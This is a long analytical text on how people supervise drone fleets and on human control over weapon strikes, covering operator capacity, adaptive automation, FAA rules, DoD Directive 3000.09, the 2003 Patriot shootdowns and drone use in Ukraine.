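Reviews of research on transparency are favourable overall. The 2024 paper summarises several, including *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024), and concludes that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without slower decisions or more workload. It also reports that studies with experts in more realistic settings, including ship navigation and nuclear plant control, have generally found better performance with transparency.

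The effects of transparency vary between experiments. In their 2025 studies, Tatasciore and colleagues found that fixed high transparency sped up decisions without making them more accurate. When they combined these results with those from their other studies of the same task, high transparency improved accuracy, saved time, reduced workload and raised trust. The combined result is a better guide to the average effect, but it comes from one kind of task, and average accuracy can rise mainly because people accept more good advice.

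In one study, experienced drone pilots gained no measurable benefit from an assistant that could explain its advice. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified pilots each manage four simulated drones mapping a wildfire (*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*). In half the trials, the assistant showed a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommended responses when the score reached 50. Pilots could type "why" in a chat window to learn what had changed the score or why the assistant recommended an action.

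The assistant made no significant difference to performance, workload, situation awareness or trust, although pilots seemed to prefer having it. With ten pilots, the study had a good chance of detecting only a very large effect. Workload was also low without the assistant, so there was little workload to reduce. The researchers described the study as exploratory, and testing hypotheses was not its main aim.

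NASA's team had scripted the assistant's messages, so we can infer little from the result about advisers built on large language models, which compose their own answers. These advisers could answer questions their designers didn't anticipate, but they could also give fluent, mistaken reasons for bad recommendations. A fair test with drone pilots would include such mistakes and count how many the pilots stopped before the aircraft acted. Asking pilots whether the explanations were clear would not be enough, because a mistaken explanation can also be clear.

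## One operator supervising many drones

Suppose the flood team from the earlier sections buys more drones but hires no more operators. Each drone searches its own part of the valley and occasionally needs help. Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one operator can supervise effectively. The simplest estimate of it uses two durations.

Neglect time is how long a drone performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore or maintain that performance. If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and each service takes 15, the operator can service four other drones before the first needs help again. Counting the first drone as well gives

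fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 60/15 + 1 = 5

This assumes that the operator moves from one drone to the next instantly. In reality, the operator has to notice which drone needs help and remember what it was doing, and the drone may have to wait its turn. If waiting and regaining awareness add 15 seconds to each service, the limit falls:

fan-out = 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3

The extra seconds matter. In Mitchell and colleagues' four-drone experiment, described earlier, most of the lost time passed before the operator realised that a drone needed attention.

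The number of drones one operator can supervise also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Drifting for a minute does little harm when a drone is photographing fields, but much more when it is landing. An operator might manage five drones in the middle of a search and only one or two when they are all landing.

### Why an average is not a safe limit

A fan-out of five works only if the drones need help at even intervals. If a storm reaches all five at once, the operator finishes with the first after 15 seconds and with the last after 75. If each drone has an intervention window of 40 seconds, the operator saves only two. The more cautious limit of three doesn't solve the problem, because at 30 seconds per drone the operator saves only the first.

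Independent faults rarely coincide. If each of four drones has a 1 per cent chance of a fault in any minute, two or more will have a fault in the same minute about once in 28 hours of flying. But bad weather, satellite jamming or a software bug can affect the whole fleet at once, so multiplying the drones' separate fault rates will greatly underestimate the risk of simultaneous faults.

Queues also grow well before the operator reaches the calculated limit. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, calculated fan-out for simulated drones inspecting buildings. Early trials with three pilots gave them average handling times of about 5 seconds for a take-off, 38 for taking manual control and 51 for planning a new route. Allowing for how often each was necessary, a drone needed help about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.8 seconds. Dividing the first number by the second gives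 10.6 drones. (This is the same formula as before, because the interval between services is the neglect time plus the interaction time.)

With 10.6 drones, the operator would be busy every second. The standard queueing model for one repairer and several machines describes what happens as the number of drones approaches 10.6, assuming that requests arrive at random and service times vary randomly around their average.

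| Drones | Average wait before the operator starts |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 12 seconds |
| 10 | about 46 seconds |
| 15 | about 2 minutes |

Whether a 46-second wait is acceptable depends on what the drone does meanwhile. In FleetScape, a drone that lost satellite positioning stopped its inspection, so the wait mainly delayed the work. A drone losing height might crash during the wait. Xu and colleagues called 10.6 drones an upper bound, because radio delays and real danger would lengthen each service, and considered 5 to 10 more practical.

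### Predicting a team's performance

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, replaced these averages with probabilities. Their model, from the late 2000s, has four parts: how a vehicle's state changes while the operator is helping it, how it changes while the operator is elsewhere, how long the operator takes to switch, and which vehicle the operator picks next. A computer draws from recorded examples of each and simulates the mission thousands of times. The results include moments when several vehicles need help at once, which a single fan-out number does not show.

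In a test of the model, 64 people searched a building with teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles, which were not aircraft. They commanded the vehicles one at a time and had eight minutes to bring out as many objects as possible before the building blew up, destroying any vehicle still inside. To pick up an object, they had to find an American city on a map, a task that stood in for interpreting a camera image.

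Larger teams collected more objects up to a size of six vehicles, but teams of eight did not do significantly better than teams of six. Losses also rose with team size. The deadline probably contributed to the losses, because every vehicle had to leave at about the same time and the operator could attend to only one at a time.

A quarter of the participants worked without extra help. Another quarter had software that suggested cities and was right 70 to 75 per cent of the time. In the third group, vehicles chose their own destinations unless the operator vetoed the choice within 15 seconds. The last group had both aids. Only the group with both aids collected significantly more objects than the group with neither. No group lost significantly fewer vehicles than the group without help, even though the vehicles that chose their own destinations also headed for an exit by themselves in the last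 minute.

Crandall and colleagues built their model from the unaided group and used it to predict results for the other three groups. Most predictions fell within the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the real results. This is encouraging, but the test was not severe, since each group had 16 people and the intervals were fairly wide. The researchers also scaled the predictions to correct errors the model had already made for the unaided group.

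The model predicted that small teams with the veto would lose fewer vehicles than unaided teams, but they lost more, though the difference was not significant. The researchers suggested that operators had trusted the automation too much, but stressed that they had no evidence for this. The model does not represent excessive trust. Its predictions for the group with both aids were also too optimistic about objects and losses. A manufacturer could use such a model to compare designs cheaply, but it would be most likely to miss the problems that automation itself causes.

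The FAA has sponsored modelling of much larger fleets. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) describes the A26 project, by three universities in ASSURE, the FAA's research alliance for drones. In one set of models, a supervisor watched up to 100 delivery drones, each with its own task. In the other, up to 11 drones coordinated to light controlled fires along a ridge. The researchers listed 38 unexpected events and 10 distractions for the delivery case alone.

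The supervisor in these models was also simulated. The plan had included a simulation with human participants, but a revision in September 2021 replaced it with more modelling. The figure of 100 drones is therefore an assumption the researchers explored, and nobody supervised that many.

ASSURE's review of about 100 earlier papers is more useful as evidence, mainly because it shows how little of the research resembles real work. It found no field studies of the kinds of missions companies plan to fly. Most participants in experiments with several drones had no drone pilot's certificate. The studies relied heavily on participants' own ratings of workload, trust and awareness, and very few measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions or lost aircraft.

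### What pilots miss as the fleet grows

NASA's 2024 wildfire simulation shows why such ratings can mislead. Ten pilots each supervised four drones, with and without the assistant described in the previous section, and could send a command to one drone, several or all four.

Dulchinos and colleagues counted how many pilots acted in two kinds of trial, one in which a single drone's battery began to drain too fast and one in which worsening weather affected all four drones.

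| Pilots who acted, out of 10 | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Battery fault in one drone | 2 | 10 |
| Bad weather for all four | 5 | 10 |

These counts suggest that the assistant helped, although the overall difference was not significant. The same ten pilots flew under both conditions, and an exact test for paired results gives p ≈ 0.008 for the battery fault and about 0.06 for the weather. Without the assistant, most pilots missed the battery fault while rating their workload low and their trust in the ground station high.

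The simulation did not combine the two faults. A drone with a failing battery needs somewhere to land soon, while the weather may require all four drones to return. A pilot facing both would have to decide which to handle first.

Awareness may weaken with even fewer drones, though the evidence is poor. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) had five military helicopter pilots assign tasks individually to up to seven simulated drones. At intervals, the pilots received a message to look at a particular drone, and eye trackers measured how long their gaze took to reach it on the map.

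The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.80 with three. Shillig and colleagues concluded that pilots were less aware of where their drones were when they controlled more than two. But none of the differences between fleet sizes was significant, and the median fell back to 0.54 seconds with four drones. The experimenters always added drones in the same order, so practice and fatigue could also have affected the times. The test covered only location, so it didn't measure whether pilots knew other things about a drone, such as whether its battery was failing.

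FleetScape is more detailed, although only six experienced pilots took part in its main experiment. Each pilot supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones, spending seven minutes on each fleet. Three times in each session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display, and asked the pilot what was happening and what would happen next.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
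| Awareness of the drones' status, from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet (calculated) | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The fleet covered more than twice as many points with 15 drones as with 5, but the pilots knew less about the condition of each drone. A company that judged the arrangement by the number of buildings inspected would see only the improvement. The fall in output per drone does not necessarily mean that pilots were overloaded, because there were only 532 points in total and the largest fleet was running out of points to cover.

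Pilots also supervised differently as the number of drones grew. With five drones, some planned better routes and took control to fly them, but with 15, most left the automation alone until an alarm sounded. One pilot said that five would be comfortable and ten would be "pushing it". Waiting for an alarm makes sense when time is short, but it leaves the largest fleets most dependent on the alarms being right.

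### Commanding a group instead of each drone

FleetScape's pilots could take manual control of only one drone at a time, and some asked for a way to command groups. Sending six drones home one at a time, at 10 seconds each, takes a minute, whereas a single command to all six might take 10 seconds. In NASA's simulation, one order could bring all four drones home from the bad weather.

A group command works best when every drone in the group needs to do the same thing. Suppose the flood operator orders six drones home around a storm, but one has too little charge for the longer route. The group command saves the operator 50 seconds, but that drone may be lost. Software can prevent this by checking each drone before accepting the order and listing any that can't safely follow it. The operator then gives one group command and handles the remaining drone separately, which is still much less work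 than directing all six individually.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tested group control at the largest scale. Its OFFSET programme developed swarms of small air and ground robots for operations in cities, and held its final field trial at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. Julie Adams and colleagues described one team's results in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). The team's commander wore a virtual-reality headset and chose tactics and areas, while software assigned the robots and worked out their routes.

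The team estimated the commander's workload from body-worn sensors. It often passed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. So the answer to the title's question is yes, for group commands in an exercise with a trained commander and a support team. This doesn't show that one person could rescue 100 aircraft with different faults. According to Xu and colleagues, the team's interface requires the commander to leave the view of the whole mission to control a single vehicle.

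A simpler approach is to fly one drone and have the others follow. In *Toward Human-Centered Swarm Control* (Eraslan and Gupta, 2025), the user of a virtual-reality rescue simulator steers a lead drone while the others hold formation and avoid obstacles by themselves. The operator has only one aircraft to steer, but the whole group has to stay together, which would suit carrying equipment better than searching a wide valley.

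Drone light shows take group control further. One crew can launch hundreds of aircraft because every drone follows a preplanned path over an area with no spectators. The crew mostly decides whether to start or stop the show. Such shows demonstrate the value of careful planning, but they provide little evidence about how many unexpected problems one person can handle.

### Directing the operator's attention

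A display can raise the limit by helping the operator find and understand the next problem faster. The order of alerts matters as much as their number. Suppose drone A will be out of reach in 60 seconds and drone B in 20, and each problem takes 15 seconds to fix. An operator who starts with A because its alarm sounded first won't finish fixing B until 30 seconds have passed, which is 10 seconds too late. Starting with B would save both drones, because B would be fixed after 15 seconds and A after 30.

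A list sorted by time remaining would show the right order, if the software can estimate that time. Severity should also count when the operator cannot save everything. Xu and colleagues recommend prioritizing dangerous combinations, such as a low battery together with lost satellite positioning.

FleetScape puts most of this information on a miniature model of the city, which the pilot sees through a headset as if it stood on a table. Each drone appears beside the building it is inspecting, along with its route and the areas it has scanned. A flat map and a written status board appear nearby. Pilots used the model most but turned to the status board for alerts. They had trouble selecting moving drones when several were close together.

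An early version of FleetScape automatically centred on the selected drone and followed it. This made taking control faster, but pilots lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom. Following one drone in this way can improve the operator's view of it while worsening the view of fourteen others. The experiment did not compare FleetScape with an ordinary screen, so it shows how pilots used the design but not how many more drones it let them supervise.

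Switching between cameras creates a similar problem, because each new picture comes from a different place and direction. One remedy is an animation that moves from the first drone's view across a computer-drawn landscape to the second's. In a simulation with several drones, these transitions improved some measures of performance and worsened none. The animation has to be brief because it uses some of the time it is meant to save.

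Touch signals can help when the operator is busy looking at something else. A small pilot study suggested that continuous vibration suits gradual changes, such as a drone drifting off course, while a single signal suits events such as a late arrival. An operator with eight drones could not tell from either type which drone was in trouble unless the signals also differed between aircraft.

### Automation that changes its level during the flight

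An operator may need more help at busy times. With adaptable automation, the operator decides when to hand over more work, while with adaptive automation the system decides, usually based on a measure of the operator's performance or workload.

Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser tested adaptive automation in 2009 with participants who supervised simulated air and ground vehicles. The participants had to identify targets, plan routes, answer messages and watch a map for changes. One group identified every target themselves, and another always had software to do it. In the adaptive group, the software started only when a participant was missing too many changes on the map.

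Permanent and adaptive automation both improved awareness and the detection of changes, and reduced workload. Adaptive automation had the larger effect on workload and detecting changes. The main argument for it is that it helped people when they were struggling.

Brian Kidwell, Gloria Calhoun and colleagues compared the two kinds of adjustable automation in 2012, in another simulation with several vehicles. People who set the level themselves reported more workload than those whose system set it for them, but they also detected more changes and felt more confident in their decisions. One likely reason is that a person who has just chosen a level knows what it is. But choosing takes effort, and an operator with three urgent alerts may be too busy to do it.

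Automatic changes can also surprise operators. Suppose the flood drones normally wait for approval before taking a detour, but when more than three requests are waiting, the system switches to letting them go ahead unless the operator vetoes the detour. The operator leaves one request unanswered, expecting the drone to hold its position, and finds it half a kilometre away. The system made the switch when the operator was busiest and least likely to read a message about it.

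This is another form of the mode error described in the Watchkeeper section. Xu and colleagues describe changes of control level as prone to this error and among the most demanding moments in supervision. The two experiments above measured workload and the detection of changes on a map, so they provide little evidence of how often a switch surprised anyone. The evidence for that danger still comes mainly from airliners.

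The level of automation may also switch back and forth. If automation starts when four requests are waiting and stops when there are three, a single answer can turn it off and the next request can turn it on again. Designers can separate the two limits, for example by starting at four and stopping at one. They can also let the system change how it sorts and displays alerts but let only the operator switch between approval and veto. That would keep much of the help and remove the most dangerous surprise, which is a switch between approval and veto that the operator didn't make.

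### What US rules allow

In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 rules govern small commercial drones. ASSURE explains that one of them prohibits a person from operating more than one aircraft at a time. The FAA can waive this rule and has long done so for light shows.

Vendor-sponsored coverage describes approvals in 2025 and 2026 that let police forces and utilities fly up to four drones per pilot. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) lists an improved waiver process using AI, but that does not confirm who holds such approvals or on what terms. The figure of four therefore depends on claims from companies with an interest in selling the aircraft.

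The FAA must find that an applicant can conduct the operation safely under the waiver's terms before it grants the waiver. This standard does not require a pilot to handle two faults at once in a test, although the FAA could make that a condition of a particular approval. Permission to fly four drones is therefore not in itself evidence that the pilot has done so.

Under the FAA's proposed Part 108, qualified operators could routinely fly drones beyond the pilot's sight instead of applying for a waiver each time, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS. The law firm Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* adds that companies holding a certificate could use larger aircraft and fleets, but would need a training programme and further safety procedures. A limit on a company's fleet does not limit how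 many drones each person supervises. A company with 40 drones and ten supervisors averages four drones per supervisor, but one supervisor could still have 15 during a busy hour.

Part 108 is not yet in force. The FAA published the proposed rule in August 2025 and, as CSIS reports, reopened comments in January 2026 on right of way and on how drones detect and avoid other aircraft. The draft final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July. It was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

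Regulators could test how pilots handle simultaneous faults without waiting for the rule. In a simulator, an examiner could give two of a pilot's four drones different faults a few seconds apart, with overlapping intervention windows. The examiner could vary which of the six possible pairs has the faults and which fault is more urgent, and could add a storm that affects all four drones. The pilot would pass a trial by dealing with both faults in time while keeping the other two drones safe.

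A few successes would not prove much. To be 95 per cent confident that pilots fail fewer than 1 in 20 such trials, a company would need 59 trials in a row without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. It could spread those trials across its pilots, but the result would then describe the group and might hide one pilot who regularly struggles.

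## Approval and veto over weapon strikes

An operator can order a drone back from an unnecessary detour but cannot undo a weapon strike, so governments, armed forces and campaigners disagree about how much of a strike a person must control. A strike takes several steps, and a person may approve one of them while software does the rest, but these groups often describe "the decision to strike" as if somebody made it at one moment.

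### From detection to impact

Suppose an operator sends a small attack drone, the kind that destroys itself on impact, against a supply truck.

| Step | With approval | With a veto | When the last effective intervention passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: noticing objects in the video | A person confirms each object that the software marks | Marked objects stay on the list unless a person removes them | When the list goes forward; nobody gets to review an unmarked object |
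| Identification: deciding what each object is | A person confirms the label | The label stands unless a person corrects it | When somebody selects a target on the strength of the label |
| Selection: choosing this truck | A person chooses it | The software chooses it, and a person can remove it | When a commander authorises the strike |
| Authorisation: permitting force | The drone waits for the order | The drone attacks after a countdown unless a person stops it | When the final run begins or the countdown ends |
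| Terminal guidance: flying the last stretch | The drone asks for confirmation before it commits itself | The drone continues unless the operator takes over | When the link fails, or the drone is too close to turn away |
| Abort: breaking off | The drone breaks off unless the operator confirms again at a set distance | The drone breaks off only if the operator orders it to | The same moment as for terminal guidance |

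An abort can still correct a mistake made at any earlier step, but only if the operator learns of it. Errors in detection are the hardest to find. If the software fails to mark two people standing behind the truck, the operator may approve the label, the target and the strike without ever considering those people.

The deadline for an abort depends on the aircraft and the link. Counting back from impact, the command must leave the ground station at least L seconds before the drone would hit, where

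L = max(J, ℓ + m)  and  m = √(2s / a)

Jamming cuts the link at time J before impact, ℓ is the link delay, and m is the time the drone needs to move sideways by a safe distance s at acceleration a. In an invented example, the drone flies at 30 metres per second, has to miss by 45 metres and can accelerate sideways at 10 m/s², so it needs 3 seconds to move that far. With a link delay of half a second, the operator can send the last useful command 3.5 seconds before impact, when the drone is about 105 metres from the truck.

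Suppose an ambulance stops beside the truck 12 seconds before impact. The operator has 8.5 seconds to notice it, understand the danger and press the abort button. But if a jammer near the truck cuts the link at 600 metres, J is 20 seconds, and the last chance to intervene passes before the ambulance arrives. The operator has probably lost the video too, and so won't know that anything has changed.

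The drone then follows its lost-link instructions. If it breaks off whenever it loses the link, an enemy can stop every attack with a jammer. If it continues, it relies on an increasingly old judgement. On a road where a vehicle passes every two minutes on average, the chance that another one arrives is about 3 per cent in the last 3.5 seconds and about 15 per cent over 20 seconds (1 − e^(−20/120)). A designer can limit this risk by making the authorisation expire after a set time, or by having the drone break off if its tracker loses the truck. The drone would have to apply either rule without help from the ground.

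### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known US rule on these questions is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which makes the deadline 3 September. The provisions described here come from the 2023 text, which a newer version may have replaced.

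The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association pointed out that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. According to the American think tank CNAS (2023), the Pentagon kept wording that had been central to the US position in talks at the United Nations.

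The directive allows weapons that select and attack targets without further input once somebody has activated them. Many people believe that it requires a human in the loop, which Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, rightly calls a myth. For some of these weapons, the directive requires a review by three senior officials before formal development and another before the weapon enters service. Its definitions determine which weapons need these reviews.

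| Example | The directive's category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone homes in on a truck that an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone searches an area and attacks any truck of a given model | Autonomous | Yes |
| A supervised system shoots down missiles in a mass attack on a crewed ship | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| A supervised system fires at people approaching a base | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |

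The first two examples differ in who chooses the individual truck. An operator may select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but all tanks of one model do not count as a specific group. The last example needs review because the exemption for defending bases and ships covers only weapons aimed at equipment.

"Fire and forget" weapons, which need no guidance from the operator after launch, also count as semi-autonomous. Crews have to use them in ways that make it likely that only the selected target will be in view when the weapon's sensor switches on. The jammed drone in the earlier example could therefore continue towards its truck without becoming an autonomous weapon under the directive. Jumping to a similar truck because of a tracking error would be a failure of a semi-autonomous weapon, but the drone would count as autonomous if its designers meant it to find another truck.

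A weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other conditions that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or request further input from the operator. When jamming has cut the link, it can comply only by ending the attack. But this rule helps only if the drone can detect that it has gone outside the limits. An ambulance beside the truck does not change the time or the area, and the drone may be unable to recognise it.

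The directive also requires displays to give clear feedback on the system's status and show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Testers must look for new operating states after software changes, and a change in how the system moves between states may require tests of the whole weapon. Such a review might have found the false landing status on Watchkeeper. The directive sets no minimum time for an operator to decide and no limit on how many targets one person may review. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that people can stop before it causes unacceptable damage, but relies on testing to show that they can.

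The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that the directive does not bind police, border forces or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

US military planning is moving towards supervision. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished in June, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and foresees systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. The doctrine adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against relying too heavily on AI. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that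 the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These statements can both be true, since the doctrine is partly about the future, but the reply does not specify which decisions count as critical.

The June memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is closer to a veto than to approval. The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that its mission includes building large numbers of affordable unmanned weapons. More weapons will mean more targets to review, unless people approve targets in groups or stop approving each one.

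### Britain and the United Nations

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision by a person or limits set before the weapon operates, so a weapon could satisfy the policy without anyone approving the individual strike.

In 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said that Britain needs to be able to take the human out of the loop when necessary. His remark is paraphrased here from a translation in Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, which carried it in an article based on a Guardian interview with David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. Carns was describing an ability he wants the armed forces to have, not ordering its use. Existing policy already counts limits set in advance as human involvement, so the remark goes beyond that policy less than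 it may seem to. Neither the policy nor the remark specifies who would decide that removing the human was necessary, or what evidence that person would need.

The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. An expert group was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Much of its discussion concerned a two-part approach, which would ban weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 to support moving towards negotiations, with the United States and Russia opposed.

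UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and wants them banned. A General Assembly vote and a drafting mandate in Geneva show how much support new rules have, but neither creates a treaty. Readers can check the review conference's final document to see whether states agreed on a text, extended the drafting group's work or did neither.

### Two allied aircraft and the Patriot

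Air defence crews have worked with approval and veto for decades, and two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war show how both can fail. The Patriot, a ground-based system, tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them either automatically or only once its crew approves.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the computer's criteria. Those criteria covered missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Patriot crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado.

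The crew had about a minute to decide, and they believed the missile was heading for them. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They had trained to recognise threats in general but not false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

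On 2 April another Patriot mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Nathan White. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, describes a mode error. A commander ordered launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

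The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 on the Patriot's performance. It found that the identification system had worked poorly, that batteries lacked a shared picture of the sky, and that crews had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. But in this war, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have raised about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

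A person made the decision to fire on the Tornado, so more human involvement would not have been enough. The firing crew needed better evidence or a reason to wait. A drone operator is in the same position if they see only a label and a symbol, or if they cannot learn what other units know about the area. Drone operators also face the same risk that a command will do more than they expect.

The comparison is less exact for attacks on the ground. The Patriot crew thought that a minute's delay might kill them, whereas an operator attacking a parked truck can often circle, look again or call off the attack. Drone operators also usually have video, though a blurred picture may leave them no better informed. The closest match is a drone that intercepts other aircraft, because it has little time, classifies objects largely by how they move, and may have friendly aircraft nearby.

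### What is known about Ukraine

Much of the debate now refers to Ukraine, where officials say drones accounted for over 80 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025. Most public accounts of how Ukrainians divide the work between people and software come from officials, manufacturers and commentators, and very few from independent researchers.

The Cipher Brief opinion article mentioned at the start describes full autonomy as rare. People generally choose the target, while software helps the drone navigate through jamming, avoid collisions and fly the last part of the attack. On small attack drones, the operator typically marks the target on the video and onboard guidance then takes over, because a jammer near the target often cuts the signal just before impact. In the table's terms, a person selects and authorises, and the drone performs the terminal guidance, which nobody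 can stop if the link is lost.

Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If so, a crew that needed five to ten drones to expect one hit would need only one or two. Companies selling the guidance make similar claims, and there are no public trial records to check them against. A fair comparison would use the same crews, targets and jamming with and without the guidance. It would also have to record what each drone hit, because a higher hit rate means less civilian harm only if the drones hit the right things.

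The same opinion article says that Avengers, the platform that finds possible targets in video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and asks whether exhausted people are still really checking them. The weekly total alone doesn't settle that question. It averages one target every 50 seconds, day and night, so six reviewers on duty around the clock could spend five minutes on each. But targets don't arrive evenly. If half of a day's total came in two hours, the same six people would have about 50 seconds for each.

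To find out whether review has become a formality, researchers would need to know how many people review proposals, how long they take, how many duplicates there are and how many proposals they reject. A low rejection rate would not prove carelessness, since the software might be good. A better test would be to insert cases with known answers into training or exercises and count how many wrong ones reviewers approve, especially when they are busy. No such results are public for Avengers.

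The shortage of time is a strong reason to let the Octopus interceptor attack drones without approval for each one. If ten attack drones arrive within a minute and each approval takes 10 seconds, the operator can approve only six interceptions in time. But Octopus could also attack the wrong target, which might mean wasting an interceptor on an enemy decoy or, as in the Patriot accidents, hitting a friendly aircraft. The safety of this arrangement therefore depends on which aircraft share the airspace and how reliably Octopus tells them apart, and the article gives no figures for either.

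Olga Matveieva and Vasil Navumau interviewed 12 drone operators serving in active combat and planned to present their findings at the Swedish Defence University in November 2026. The operators spent most of their time on maintenance, repair and coordination, using a changing mix of military, commercial and volunteer-supplied equipment that they had to keep adapting to jamming and damage. When operators were exhausted, the whole system worked less well, and it recovered when they rotated and rested. Twelve interviews can't show how often these problems affect a strike, and the published summary does not cover who selects targets. But the findings make it risky to assume that the person reviewing a target is rested and has working equipment.

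### How much control should people keep?

Some people want a human to approve every strike. The AI company Anthropic clashed over this with the Pentagon, which uses its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, says that AI only processes data and cannot judge whether somebody is a civilian or whether a death would be proportionate to the military gain.

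Their case is strongest when there is time. If a crew can watch a building for an hour, waiting for a person's approval does little harm, and that person may know something the software does not. The case is weaker when the person has only a few seconds and sees only what the software has selected. The professional airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment approved faulty proposals, and the Patriot crew fired at an ally after checking everything their procedure required. A rule that requires approval therefore needs to specify what evidence the person must have and how soon the approval expires, because otherwise an armed force can comply just by adding an approval button.

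Better software could eventually address part of Amodei's argument, because it is about reliability. Cole's argument is about what kind of thing can make a moral judgement, which test results alone cannot settle. His argument applies most clearly to a drone that chooses its own targets. A drone following a truck that a person selected is not making the judgement he describes, although it can't reconsider if the situation changes.

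Omand is among those who accept supervision or limits set beforehand. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants. He has since changed his mind, because war has become faster and AI has improved. He proposes an "adaptive moral control layer", in which a person weights six variables before each mission, such as the share of civilians expected around the target. The drone would apply those settings when there was no time to ask a person.

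When people set limits in advance, they can discuss them for hours and consult lawyers instead of deciding in seconds, but they haven't yet seen the scene. If the operator expects few civilians on a road and a bus then breaks down there, the setting protects the passengers only if the drone detects the bus and gives its own estimate more weight than the operator's. That depends on the detector and on whether its confidence is calibrated for that place. Limits that don't require such recognition, such as a small area, a short time or a ban on attacking people, are easier to enforce and test.

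Omand also believes the result could be ethically better than human decisions and cause less accidental harm. This is possible, but he gives no test results in the published interview. He has held senior posts in defence companies and advises an investment firm, so he may have an interest in the technology as well as expertise in it. A reasonable test would give software and trained crews the same recorded scenes and time limit, and count wrongful strikes and missed valid targets for each. It would have to include scenes unlike those used to train the software.

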